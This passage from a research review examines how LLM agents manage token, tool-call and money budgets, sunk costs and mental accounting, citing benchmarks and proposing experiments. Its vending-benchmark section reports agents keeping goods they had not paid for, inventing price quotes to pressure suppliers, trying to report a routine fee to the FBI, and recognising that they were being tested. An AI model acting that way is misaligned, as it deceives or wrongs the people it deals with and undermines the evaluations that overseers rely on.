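Past failures can also carry information, which may favor continuing or stopping. Suppose a document is equally likely to be in any of ten folders, and an agent has opened five without finding it. The chance that it is in the next folder has risen from 10% to 20%. Now suppose the agent is using a search tool that has an even chance of being broken. A working tool returns something useful 60% of the time, and a broken one never does. After five useless results, there is a 99% chance that the tool is broken. Five failures make persisting more sensible in the first case and less sensible in the second, although the agent has spent the same number of steps.

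### What an agent's log must contain

A list of actions and costs cannot separate these cases. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) show how to collect more evidence. They gave agents a search tool that sometimes failed. After each result, they asked the agent on a separate copy of the conversation whether the result was useful. On another copy, they asked it to estimate its chance of success if it continued and if it answered at once. The agent did not see either copy when it chose its next action, so the questions did not affect that choice. They also replayed the conversation from the same point and made the agent answer.

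On 284 questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged five results in a row useless. When the replays made it answer at that point, it was right on 114 of them, but on its own it stopped to answer only one. This does not prove a sunk-cost error, because an agent that always searches until its budget runs out would do the same even if it had spent nothing. Continuing is also not a sunk-cost error if the agent wrongly expects to succeed, as many models do in *BAGEN* (2026) long after a task has become hopeless.

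To tell these causes apart, a log needs the following entries at each decision:

| Entry | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Amount spent on each approach, and the budget left | Whether persistence rises with past spending |
| Expected cost of finishing and of the best alternative | Whether earlier work has made finishing cheaper |
| Judgment of the latest result and forecast of success | Whether the agent misread its prospects |
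| Value of the unfinished work if the agent stops | Whether stopping would recover anything |
| Full state of the task, including files and tool results | What happens when a researcher replays the decision |

The timing of these entries matters. *$R^3$-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of models working under shared budgets, counts a change of strategy only if the model adopted a plan, then observed something new, then revised the plan. It could not classify allocation decisions from logs that lacked the budget at the moment of choice. It also has a category for giving up too early, which applies only if the model did not take a specific, feasible next step. Without that category, an agent that quits at the first setback would look free of sunk-cost errors.

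After saving the full state, a researcher can change the recorded past expense, for example from $8 to $1, and keep the files, remaining costs and prospects the same. If the agent continues more often in the $8 version, past spending has affected its choice. The agent's forecast of success cannot replace this test, because sunk costs may distort the forecast too. When Arkes and Blumer asked about the airplane's chance of financial success, people who had already invested put it at 41% on average, against 34% for those who had not. A researcher could check for a similar distortion in an agent by comparing its forecasts with how often replays from the same point succeed.

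## Token and tool-call budgets

How an agent spends its tokens and tool calls depends partly on the information it has about its remaining budget. With a silent cap, the prompt never mentions a limit, but software outside the model counts the spending and ends the run when the limit is reached. A developer can instead state the limit once, at the start, and leave the agent to keep track. The software can also add a running counter to the text the agent reads before each step. The system in *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) states the total first, reports the balance each time the agent uses another tenth of the total, and tells the agent to finish when little is left.

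Telling an agent about a limit and enforcing it are separate choices. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a token limit that a developer sets for a whole task, including the model's reasoning and tool results. The model receives a countdown, but the limit is only advisory. Anthropic also offers a hard cap, which Avilla (2026) describes in *Budgets*. The platform adds up a session's cost and pauses the session at the limit, which the developer can then raise or remove.

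Even a hard cap can allow some overspending. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalog of overrun incidents, includes a test of a gateway that receives the cost of a call only after the call returns. Under a $5 cap, an agent that has spent $4.90 could still make a 40-cent call and finish at $5.30.

### The balance as a vector

An agent usually has limits on several resources at once. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, write its balance as a vector with one entry for tool calls and one for tokens:

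bₜ = (tool calls left, tokens left)

bₜ₊₁ = bₜ − C(aₜ)

Here C(aₜ) is what the action at step t uses up. If an agent has 10 calls and 4,000 tokens left and writes 300 tokens to run one search, its remaining budget is (9, 3,700). This version counts only tokens the model writes.

Neither the token budget nor the tool-call budget may fall below zero, and the formula has no exchange rate between them, so an agent cannot give up a search to gain tokens. Planning around each limit separately is therefore not mental accounting.

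### One limit per tool or one for all

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, tested both kinds of limit. In their main experiments, agents answered hard research questions with one tool for searching the web and another for reading a page. Each tool had its own limit, usually 100 calls, and the run ended when either ran out. If cᵢ is the number of calls to tool i, the two kinds of limit are:

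Per tool: cᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every tool i

Shared: c₁ + c₂ + … ≤ B

Per-tool limits split an agent's budget into separate pots, and one can run out while another is nearly full. With 30 calls per tool, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the search limit on 43% of questions but never reached the limit on reading pages, a tool it used about once per question. A higher search limit would have helped in some of those runs, but a higher page-reading limit would have made no difference. A shared limit of 60 would have let the agent use the spare calls for searches. But the gain would probably have been small, since raising both limits from 30 to 100 increased accuracy only from 9.0% to 10.0%.

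Dividing work among several agents also creates separate budgets. When one agent hands a task to another in *Concordat*, the software subtracts the second agent's allowance from the first agent's balance so that they can't both spend it. An early version accepted negative allowances, which let an agent increase its own balance by assigning one to another agent.

### The Budget Tracker

Liu and colleagues mainly asked whether agents do better when they can see their balance. Their Budget Tracker begins with brief advice on how to use the tools when the balance is high or low. After each tool result, it adds a short list of the calls used and remaining for each tool. The model needs no extra training.

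Across three models and three sets of search questions, the tracker raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, went from 12.6% to 14.6% on BrowseComp, a set of questions that require persistent web searching. With the tracker and a limit of 10 calls per tool, it scored 12.8% at 6.8 cents a question. Without the tracker, reaching about the same accuracy took a limit of 100 calls per tool and 9.9 cents a question.

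The tracker did not reduce the agent's spending at a given limit. With 10 calls per tool, the agent spent 5.2 cents without the tracker and 6.8 cents with it, because the agent with the tracker ran more searches and read more pages. Agents without the tracker often stopped with most of their calls unused, so knowing how many calls remained gave agents a reason to continue.

Liu and colleagues tested a shared limit on tool calls using 114 retail customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, in which an agent talks with a simulated customer and uses tools to resolve a request. Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted each task four times and could divide 10, 30 or 50 calls among the tools in any proportion.

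| Shared limit | Average success, no tracker | Average success, tracker | All four attempts succeed, no tracker | All four attempts succeed, tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 calls | 47.8% | 55.5% | 21.9% | 27.2% |
| 30 calls | 59.0% | 61.4% | 26.3% | 28.9% |
| 50 calls | 59.0% | 63.2% | 26.3% | 36.0% |

Without the tracker, the agent had identical results with limits of 30 and 50 calls. It used 6.6 calls on average, so neither limit affected it. With the tracker, it still averaged fewer than seven calls, but it succeeded on all four attempts at eight more tasks with a limit of 50 than with a limit of 30. This difference may be due to chance. If the difference is real, the agent was responding to the number the tracker showed, since it seldom came close to running out of calls.

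The largest gain was on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects. With a shared limit of 50 calls, Gemini 3 Flash solved 36.8% without the tracker and 55.4% with it. Both versions used about 46 calls, so many runs must have ended at or near the limit. An agent without a count of its remaining calls may run out with a repair nearly finished, which probably explains much of the difference.

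### A placebo for the budget sentence

The tracker adds both text and information about the balance to the prompt, and Liu and colleagues had no comparison that separated the two. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) added such a comparison, based on the use of placebos in medicine.

The agent repaired short programs. At each turn, the model read a faulty program, wrote a complete replacement and received the number of hidden tests the replacement passed. The main model was Qwen3-Coder 30B, a fairly small open model. The full study comprised 5,835 runs, and the main comparison used 136 programs, each repaired four times under five conditions.

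The comparison had five conditions and used a cap of 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts. Two conditions did not enforce the cap, and only one of those stated the budget in the prompt. The other three enforced the cap and differed only in whether the prompt added nothing, stated the budget, or included a placebo sentence of similar length that described the task as one item in a batch of automated evaluations. Every run also had a hidden safety limit of 40,000 tokens.

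| Condition | Programs repaired | Tokens per run | Tokens per repaired program | Variance between repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, no sentence | 73.5% | 10,088 | 13,720 | 0.035 |
| Budget stated but not enforced | 76.5% | 9,281 | 12,136 | 0.039 |
| Cap, no sentence | 53.5% | 630 | 1,179 | 0.059 |
| Cap, placebo sentence | 60.7% | 602 | 992 | 0.050 |
| Cap, budget stated | 57.9% | 609 | 1,053 | 0.057 |

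Enforcing the cap without a sentence lowered the repair rate by 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 15.4 to 25.0) and cut the tokens used per repaired program by a factor of nearly 12. Most of the saving came from stopping runs that were making no progress. A quarter of the uncapped runs continued to the safety limit, and they used most of the tokens in that condition.

Stating the budget raised the repair rate by 4.4 points compared with saying nothing, while the placebo sentence, which didn't mention a budget, raised it by 7.2 points. Compared with the placebo, stating the budget lowered the rate by 2.8 points, with a confidence interval from −6.2 to +0.7. Without the placebo, researchers would have attributed the 4.4-point improvement to the budget information.

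The result was similar under other conditions. With a cap that allowed about one attempt, stating the budget lowered the repair rate by 4.2 points relative to the placebo. With a counter updated at every turn, the rate was 58.0%, compared with 58.7% with a neutral line inserted equally often. Under a cap, results also varied more between repeated runs. Nabi and colleagues point out that part of this increase is arithmetic, because outcomes have more room to vary when the success rate is closer to 50%.

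The placebo was not perfectly neutral, because it told the model that it was in an evaluation, which may change how a model works. Nabi and colleagues tried only one placebo sentence in the main comparison. Testing a set of unrelated sentences would show whether the wording mattered.

The model also did little to stay within an unenforced limit. It was told it had 1,532 tokens, but 121 of 544 runs continued to the safety limit, which was more than 20 times the stated budget.

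These results don't overturn the 18.6-point gain on SWE-bench, which is much larger than the placebo effect. Knowing the balance also helps differently in the two tasks. Nabi and colleagues' software tested every program automatically, so an agent with two attempts had little to plan and nothing to submit before time ran out. Tool calls are also easier to count than tokens. But any added sentence might have produced the gains of 1.0 to 2.6 points on search questions.

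### Estimating what a task still needs

Knowing its remaining budget is of limited use to an agent that cannot estimate how much more the task will take. *BAGEN* tests this ability for internal budgets (tokens), which the model's computation uses up, and external budgets (money, time and storage space), which its actions use up. In the paper's warehouse simulation, an agent orders stock over 24 weeks under separate limits on dollars, weeks and space.

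The method starts with a complete run that has no budget limit. The researchers then replay the record up to each step and ask the same model how much more it will need. The model gives a lower and an upper bound, or declares the task impossible. If the true remaining need is R and the model's interval runs from l to h, the score for a successful run is:

S = max(0, 1 − (h − l)/R) if l ≤ R ≤ h, and 0 otherwise

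Suppose the task needs another 1,000 tokens. An interval from 800 to 1,200 scores 0.6. One from 600 to 900 scores zero because it excludes 1,000, and one from 500 to 1,600 scores zero because it is too wide to be useful.

The study tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant. Models that completed more tasks were not reliably better at these estimates. On a set of search questions, Opus succeeded most often (75.8%), but its intervals contained the true figure only 23.1% of the time, compared with 36.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

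*BAGEN* reports a correlation of about 0.35 between task success and budget awareness, but does not make clear how awareness was measured. One passage names interval accuracy, the share of intervals that contain the true value, while another names the ability to predict whether a task can succeed. The paper reports 20 model and task pairs but lists success rates for only 15. Across those 15, the correlation between success and interval accuracy is about 0.44. With so few pairs, either figure is compatible with anything from no relationship to a strong one.

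The evidence of optimism is stronger. In all four environments, all five models underestimated how much more they would need more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. They usually predicted failure only in the last fifth of the run.

Although these warnings come late, stopping a run when the model first called the task impossible would have saved between 28% (Opus 4.7) and 64% (GPT-5.2 Instant) of the tokens in failed runs. It would also have lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. These savings don't account for the tokens needed to ask for an estimate at every step.

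Training helped more with recognizing hopeless tasks than with estimating remaining need. On a box-pushing puzzle, training on examples raised a small Qwen model's accuracy in judging feasibility from 25.5% to about 90%. Even after further training by trial and error, the ranges it predicted for its remaining need contained the true value only 47% of the time.

### When calls become more expensive

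Models also respond unreliably to prices. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) divide the decision to use a tool into three questions: whether the model needs help, whether the tool would improve its answer, and whether the improvement is worth the cost. They tested six open models and GPT-5.5 on each task with the tool forbidden, required and optional.

When the open model GPT-OSS-120B already described a subject accurately, requiring a search made its answer less accurate in 48 of 150 cases. Asked about "Sky Blue", it correctly described the color from memory, but after a search it wrote about an English football club with that nickname.

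Wu and colleagues tested affordability by giving the models 500 questions and a budget of $10,000, and varying the price of a search from zero to $10,000. Each prompt listed the price, the budget, the questions answered and the searches made so far. One version also included the number of searches remaining. Models could keep searching after exceeding the budget.

When the models could see how many searches remained, most searched less as the price of a search rose, but they still exceeded the budget. Qwen3-30B-A3B stayed closest to the budget. Gemma 3 27B and another version of Qwen3 30B often overspent even at prices above $50, when they could afford fewer than 200 searches. When the models had to work out the number of remaining searches themselves, none controlled its spending.

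It would be reasonable for the models to search equally often at $5 and $10. At any price up to $20, the budget covers a search for every question, and the models had no other use for the money. Above $20, each search leaves one fewer for later questions, so the overspending at $50 is clear evidence of poor budgeting.

Wu and colleagues then trained a small classifier to predict from a model's internal activations whether it needed help. When searches were available for only 40% of questions, giving them to the questions with the highest predicted need raised Gemma 3 27B's score from 0.67 to 0.71. GPT-OSS-120B's score stayed at 0.72. The classifier had the advantage of ranking all the questions before assigning any searches, while the models had to decide on each question as it came.

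### Planning outside the model

Another remedy is to have separate software check the agent's plan against the budget. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents INTENT, which does this before each purchase when tools have different prices. It simulates the remaining steps as if every call will succeed, then adjusts each price for the chance of failure. If a $10 call has an even chance of producing what the agent needs, INTENT counts it as $20, because the agent will need two attempts on average. If the adjusted total exceeds the balance, INTENT blocks the call and shows the agent the simulated steps with their predicted chances of success, so it can revise its plan.

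The test used 765 tasks, each with a budget of 50 and tools priced between 5 and 50 per call. Any task on which the agent overspent counted as a failure. An agent that only read the prices and its spending so far solved 30.9% of tasks and overspent on 32.8% with GPT-4.1 mini. With GPT-5 nano, it solved 48.5% and overspent on 12.4%. With INTENT, the agents never overspent, and they solved 63.8% of tasks with GPT-4.1 mini and 76.0% with GPT-5 nano.

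Part of that gain came from enforcing the budget. An older method that gives each tool a fixed quota of calls also prevented overspending, and it solved 46.4% and 57.7%. INTENT's planning probably accounts for much of the remaining gain. It also made the agents less sensitive to price changes of up to 50% in either direction. But INTENT used 1.7 to 2.4 times as many tokens as an agent with no cost information, so it saves tool fees partly by spending more on computation.

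Li and colleagues' budget-aware tree search controls which line of inquiry an agent pursues. The agent keeps several unfinished attempts at a question, and the same model rates how much progress each has made. The software then chooses an attempt to extend, with a probability proportional to:

w = V^(1/r)

V is the attempt's rating, and r is the fraction left of whichever budget, tokens or tool calls, is closer to running out. Suppose two attempts have ratings of 0.8 and 0.4. With a full budget, the software picks the better one 67% of the time. With a quarter of the budget left, the exponent is 4 and the software picks the better one 94% of the time. The search therefore explores widely at first and concentrates on the highest-rated attempts as the budget runs down.

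On four sets of questions that require combining facts from several documents, GPT-OSS-20B with the tree search gave the exact answer 33.8% of the time using 5 tool calls. A majority vote over independent attempts scored 33.4% with 20 calls and four times the token limit. At the middle budget of 10 calls, the tree search scored 38.8% with the adjustment for the remaining budget and 30.9% without it, so the adjustment accounts for much of the gain.

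### From budget handling to mental accounting

None of these experiments gave the same resource two different labels. A running counter gives an agent more information, a limit on each tool restricts what it may do, and a higher price reduces what it can afford. Each can change the behavior of an agent that treats tokens and tool calls as fungible, so the change isn't by itself evidence of mental accounting. Overspending isn't evidence of it either, since an agent that ignores a stated limit is giving its account too little weight.

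*BAGEN* does not fill this gap. Its warehouse has several budgets, but each is an independent limit, and the study leaves budgets that agents can exchange for future work.

*$R^3$-Bench* comes closer because six problems compete for one shared budget. Each model received either 20% or 80% of what it normally used on such a set. With the 80% budget and no tools, three of six models solved fewer problems than they would have with a fixed sixth of the budget for each problem. Separate fixed budgets might therefore have helped them. However, the comparison favors the equal split, because a problem counted as solved under that split if any recorded attempt succeeded within a sixth of the budget.

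The benchmark also recorded why models missed problems they could solve on their own. Under the tighter budget, they had most often spent the budget on other problems. Under the looser one, they more often stopped after making partial progress. In both cases, the models divided a shared budget poorly, and the problems had no labeled allowances that could have influenced the division.

### An experiment with labeled compute

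A direct test would keep the total computation the same and change only the labels. Suppose an agent has 30 credits for a research task, and a web search and a run of its checking program each use one credit. Both return results of the same length, so they add about the same number of tokens to the agent's record. In half the runs, the counter shows 20 credits labeled "research" and 10 labeled "checking", and in the other half it shows 10 for research and 20 for checking.

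The prompt includes the rule that any credit can be spent on either action. When one pot is empty, the software draws on the other at no charge. The transfer is automatic because an agent that had to issue a command for it might avoid doing so to save tokens. The prompt also includes a note that a random draw set the split, since an agent could otherwise reasonably read a large "checking" pot as advice to check more.

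If the agent treats credits as fungible, it will run the same number of checks on average under both splits. The strength of the labels is:

label effect = (checks with 20 labeled − checks with 10 labeled) / 10

A value of 0 means the labels had no effect, and a value of 1 means checks rose one for one with the labeled amount. If the agent averages 12 checks with the smaller pot and 17 with the larger, the effect is 0.5.

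The researcher should first see how the agent divides 30 unlabeled credits. If it normally runs about 15 checks, both splits differ from its own choice and can reveal an effect. If the number of checks has a standard deviation of 5 between runs, the researcher needs about 100 runs per split for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two checks.

Several comparisons would help explain an effect. Naming the pots "A" and "B" would test whether dividing the balance matters without meaningful labels. Using a single pot and an unrelated sentence of the same length would control for the added text, a control that is essential given Nabi and colleagues' results. Half the runs should list "checking" first, in case the agent favors whichever pot it reads first. A final version would forbid transfers in the prompt, in which case the agent should stay within each pot.

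The software should also record what happens when a pot runs out. An agent that stops searching with an empty "research" pot and 8 "checking" credits left may have finished. But if the same agent usually keeps searching from that point when the 8 credits are unlabeled, the label has prevented searches that could have helped.

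## Agents that pay with money

An agent that buys from outside sellers can lose money in ways that an agent spending only tokens cannot. A seller may overcharge the agent or bill it twice, and the agent often cannot reverse a payment. Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), in *Agent Money Benchmark*, gave agents a wallet and compared each payment with the seller's quote, the data delivered and the agent's final answer. They tested 12 configurations, each a model with particular settings, on 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers and 76 research questions with live data.

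The agents made real payments, typically of a few cents or less. They paid in USDC, a digital currency meant to be worth one dollar, over the Solana blockchain. They used x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a single web request. BlockRun, the company behind the benchmark, also runs the gateway that connected the agents to the models, so it has a stake in the results. Each configuration attempted each task only once.

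### Sellers that charge twice

In the payment tasks, a client set a budget and asked for an answer and an expense report. The main challenge was calculation in 27 of the 80 tasks, buying enough data within the budget in 27, and dealing with dishonest sellers in 26. Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra did best, each passing 79 tasks without a payment or budget error. GPT-6 Luna passed only 36.

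Agents that kept to a budget could still be cheated by dishonest sellers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed all 27 budget tasks but only seven of the 26 with dishonest sellers. Across all configurations, agents accepted 60 of the 343 quotes that were above the listed price. When a seller asked them to pay again for data they had already bought, they paid in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine of its repeat requests, and Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine of its own.

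One of these cases raises a question about sunk costs. Opus and Sonnet had each spent $0.012 of a $0.024 budget when a seller asked for a second payment for a company filing. Sonnet paid another $0.001 and failed the task. Opus refused, bought the filing from another seller for $0.010, and passed.

A buyer who looked only at future costs might have paid again, as Sonnet did, because the first payment was gone and the second was a tenth of the other seller's price. Opus's refusal to pay twice resembles people's refusal to replace a lost theater ticket, but Opus also had a good reason to refuse, since a seller that bills twice may bill a third time. A researcher could separate the two explanations by having a network fault destroy the first delivery and making clear that the seller was not to blame. An agent that still chose the $0.010 filing over an equally good one for $0.001 would probably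 be counting the first payment as part of the cheaper filing's price.

### How the benchmark calculates waste

The total cost of a task t adds the data fees to the price of the tokens the model reads and writes, known as the cost of inference:

Cₜ = Dₜ + inference cost

Chen, Hsieh and Fu then decide what fraction of that cost, uₜ, to count as wasted. For a payment task, it is 0 if the agent passes and 1 if it fails. For a research answer with a quality score of Q out of 100, it is 1 − Q/100. The wasted share of spending on each kind of task is:

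r = Σ Cₜuₜ / Σ Cₜ

The headline figure assumes that a client spends $100, half on each kind of task:

W = 50 × r(payments) + 50 × r(research)

Claude Fable 5.2 had the lowest waste. Its shares were 2.7% for payments and 39.2% for research, which makes W about $21.0. GPT-6 Luna had the highest waste, at $70.8. Fable's lead is uncertain because its 95% interval, $12.5 to $29.4, includes GPT-6.1 Sol's estimate of $24.6.

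"Waste" has a broad meaning here. If an answer scores 80 out of 100, a fifth of its cost counts as wasted, even if the client is satisfied with it. The entire cost of a payment task, including inference, counts as wasted if the agent makes a single duplicate payment of $0.001.

The formula also gives expensive questions more weight. GPT-6 Astra missed 31% of the available points when every question counted equally, but 66% when Chen, Hsieh and Fu weighted the questions by cost. All 12 configurations did worse under cost weighting. Difficult questions take more work and tend to earn lower scores, so the drop alone does not show that the agents kept paying for hopeless searches.

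Dividing the $100 into two equal accounts also affects the ranking. Fable 5.2 wastes a smaller share of its spending than Opus 5.5 on both payments and research, but it wastes more of its total spending, 24.4% compared with 20.2%. This is because Opus spent about 63% of its money on the payment tasks, where both models wasted little, while Fable spent about 41% of its money there.

### A budget for data but not for computation

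The client's budget limited only the data fees, Dₜ. On the research questions, Fable spent an average of $0.0068 per question on data and $2.2028 on inference, so 99.7% of the cost fell outside the budget. Over all 76 questions, it spent about $0.52 on data and $167 on inference. Across the 12 configurations, inference made up 58.4% to 99.9% of research costs.

Because inference costs so much more than data, spending less on data can raise the total cost. A web search in the benchmark cost about $0.010. For Fable, an extra search would pay for itself if it shortened inference on an average question by half a percent. To minimize the client's total cost, an agent should buy a search whenever it expects the search to cut inference costs by at least the search's price.

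The designers created the split between data and inference spending, so an agent that counts cents on data and ignores dollars on inference is not necessarily doing mental accounting. They limited data purchases but not inference, and an agent could not use money saved on one to pay for the other. Even an agent that treats all money as fungible would have to obey the data limit. Fable may also have spent little on data because it needed little. In the published examples, the data budgets for research questions were $0.030 and $0.060, well above its average data spending.

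A test of the model's own accounting would need a single budget for data and inference. Suppose the agent has $2.50 for a question and can see what it has spent on each. In half the runs, the prompt labels $0.05 of the budget "data", and in the other half it labels $0.50 that way. The prompt also states that the labels are arbitrary and that the agent may spend any of the money on either. If the agent buys more data when the larger amount is labeled "data", the label has influenced it.

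### Forecasting the cost of a job

An agent has to predict how much reasoning a task will take to compare a data fee with the cost of more reasoning. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) asked six models to estimate, before each of 93 software repairs, their probability of success and the number of tokens they would use.

The models completed 75% to 81% of the repairs, but their average forecasts of success ranged from 61% for GPT-5-mini to 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. All six underestimated their token use. Gemini's estimates averaged 1,801 tokens and its actual use averaged 55,969, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's averages were 18,333 and 53,085. Fradkin and Krishnan report the median ratio of estimated to actual tokens as 0.02 in their main text and 0.19 in an appendix. The appendix figure fits the models' averages much better.

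Part of the error may come from the prompt, which asked about "one full solve attempt", although the actual runs let the model test its code and revise it over many turns. A model that imagined writing a single answer would have given a much lower estimate. Still, models in *BAGEN* also underestimated the tokens they would need.

Fradkin and Krishnan used the forecasts to calculate what each model should charge for a repair. If p is the probability of success and failure carries a $2 penalty, the lowest price at which the model breaks even is:

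b = [token cost + 2(1 − p)] / p

Without the token cost, Gemini's average forecast of 92.9% gives a price of about $0.15, and GPT-5.2's forecast of 63.2% gives $1.16. A model won a simulated auction if its price was below a limit drawn at random between zero and $1. Gemini won 84.6% of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%. Yet both models completed 80.6% of the repairs, so a price of about $0.48 would have been right for both.

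Giving the models a summary of their past results corrected their confidence more than their estimates of token use. The average forecast of success rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the true rate of 79.0%, but the median ratio of estimated to actual tokens rose only from 0.19 to 0.25. An agent that underestimates its token use this much could spend too little on data and too much on reasoning even if it treated every dollar alike.

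### Whether a larger budget changes the choice of tool

Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *EcoAgent-Bench*, put cheap and expensive tools on the same price list and tested whether agents pay more only when they need to. A keyword search costs 18 units, reading a document 22, a broader web search 70, a deep research tool 260 and help from a person 520. The 304 tasks call for different decisions:

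| Tasks | Number | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Answer missing from local documents | 115 | Pay for deep research |
| Answer available from a cheap search | 72 | Avoid deep research |
| All evidence already supplied | 107 | Choose a cheap or an expensive model, depending on difficulty |
| Question based on a false premise | 10 | Check the evidence and decline to answer |

An agent that always makes the same choice can score well if most tasks reward that choice. Wu, Gong and colleagues therefore calculate separate success rates for tasks designed around upgrading and tasks designed around saving, and report the lower rate. One scripted program that always bought deep research succeeded on 76.3% of all tasks, but on 12.2% of those in its worse group.

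That program was one of four fixed programs in the first of three tracks. These programs had access to the correct answers and were included to check the design, not to compete. In the second track, Claude Sonnet, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose among the priced tools. In the third, four coding agents worked with files in a workspace.

The coding agents had better lower rates (44.6% to 53.6%) than the models with priced tools (3.6% to 7.3%). But Wu, Gong and colleagues calculated the coding agents' costs afterwards, from running time and file changes. The agents never saw these costs, so only the track with priced tools shows how models respond to prices.

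The three models tested made different mistakes. Sonnet exceeded the budget on 74% of the tasks that needed only a cheap search, and Gemini exceeded it on 99%. GPT-5.4 spent little but often gave up or guessed, and it never bought deep research on the 115 tasks that required it.

Wu, Gong and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4 budgets of 202, 370 and 644 units. Solving one of those 115 tasks through deep research cost about 322 units in total, so only the two larger budgets could cover it. If the model had avoided deep research because of the price, it should have bought it much more often with 370 units than with 202. But it bought deep research on none of the tasks with the smallest budget, one with the middle budget and three with the largest. It used no tools at all in 64% to 79% of runs, so its main problem was probably that it didn't look for evidence.

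On tasks that needed only a cheap search, Gemini had a budget of 90, 240 or 480 units. Deep research cost 260 units, so only the largest budget covered it. Gemini used deep research on 1.4% of these tasks with the two smaller budgets and 19.4% with the largest. It seemed to respond to what it could afford, but the deep research it bought was unnecessary for these tasks.

Wu, Gong and colleagues summarize the problem as "Budget compliance is not budget conditioning," meaning that an agent can stay within a limit without using it to decide what to buy. The three models are older than those in *Agent Money Benchmark*, and newer ones may do better. The sweep also varied the size of the budget but not how it was divided into pots, so it did not test for mental accounting.

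### Cash, stock and fees in a vending business

A business gives an agent several balances to manage over a long period. Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, built an early test in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, orders goods by email and has them moved from storage to the machine. The score is the agent's net worth:

net worth = cash in hand + cash in the machine + unsold stock at its wholesale price

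The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged $2,218 over five runs. One person who played for five hours finished with $844. Sonnet's worst run ended with $476 and no sales, and all the models had runs that went badly wrong.

In the logs, agents lost track of individual balances. In its most profitable run, Sonnet ordered new products when the machine ran low, although goods remained in storage. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting money. In another run, Sonnet misunderstood a delivery, decided to close the business and then tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a financial crime.

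Ordering goods that are already in storage could be mental accounting, with separate accounts for the storage room and the machine. But the agent is at least as likely to have forgotten the goods, because it could see only the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history unless it looked something up. To test this, a researcher could list the storage room's contents just before each order. If the agent still ordered goods it didn't need, forgetting would not explain it.

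Backlund and Petersson also varied the fee for GPT-4o mini. A fixed fee that an agent owes whatever it does should not affect its orders unless the agent is short of cash. Raising the fee to $5 ended every run within 100 simulated days. Removing the fee did not increase sales, because the model often waited for the next day. The experiment had only five runs per setting, so it is weak evidence about whether the model kept a separate account for fees.

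The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers demanding refunds. It scores agents only on their bank balance at the end. Card payments reach the bank automatically, but the agent has to collect cash from the machine. Under the original scoring, $60 left in the machine and $200 of unsold stock would have added $260 to an agent's score, but now they add nothing. An agent should therefore sell its stock and collect its cash before the year ends.

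Scores have risen a lot. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese-language news report by 新智元, lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with $16,484 and GPT-6 Astra second with $15,515 in mid-November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, which had the lowest waste in *Agent Money Benchmark*, came twelfth with $9,628. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods. It also recognized the benchmark and suspected that failed suppliers and complaining customers were part of the test.

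As with the data budgets, these scores leave out most of the cost of running the model. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that a simulated year cost $810 to run with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Sol earned $14,428 in the simulation, and Astra earned $1,087 more. If the simulated dollars were real, subtracting the running costs would reduce Astra's lead to $381.

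The agents may have to pay for computation inside the simulation. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a third-party summary, lists a price of $100 per million output tokens among the instructions. If the agent pays this from its bank balance, 10,000 tokens of reasoning cost $1, or half the daily fee. The agent would then buy reasoning and stock with the same money, as it should in a test of fungibility.

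Scoring agents by their final balance also rewards conduct that a client might not want. Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and that Claude Opus 5.5 invented price quotes to bargain with suppliers. *AutoVend* (2026) notes that a final balance also reveals little about why an agent succeeded, and describes newer benchmarks that trace gains and losses to particular actions.

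Agents have done worse in real businesses. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes vending agents that made no meaningful profit even with regular human help. One sold store credit at its happy-hour price, in effect borrowing from customers on terrible terms. If a customer pays $80 for $100 of credit, the agent gains $80 in cash but owes $100 of goods. An agent that looks only at its cash will count the $80 as income, even though it is in effect a loan.

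In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents devise and run their own businesses. In December 2026, the 15 businesses at the top of its page had together made 12 sales and lost $2,742. New businesses often lose money at first, so these early results are better evidence of how hard it is to find customers than of how the agents divide their budgets.

### Five kinds of spending failure

An agent can waste the same dollar for several reasons, and each calls for a different test:

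| Failure | Example | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost records | Ordering goods already in storage | The agent stops when the prompt lists its stock |
| Arithmetic | Adding up correctly recorded expenses wrongly | The entries are right and the total is wrong |
| Deception by sellers | Paying a false second bill | The agent pays correctly when sellers are honest |
| Poor value for money | Buying deep research when a cheap search is enough | A cheaper purchase would have given an equally good answer |
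| Treatment of pots | Refusing a useful purchase because one labeled pot is empty | Moving money between pots changes the purchase, although transfers are free |

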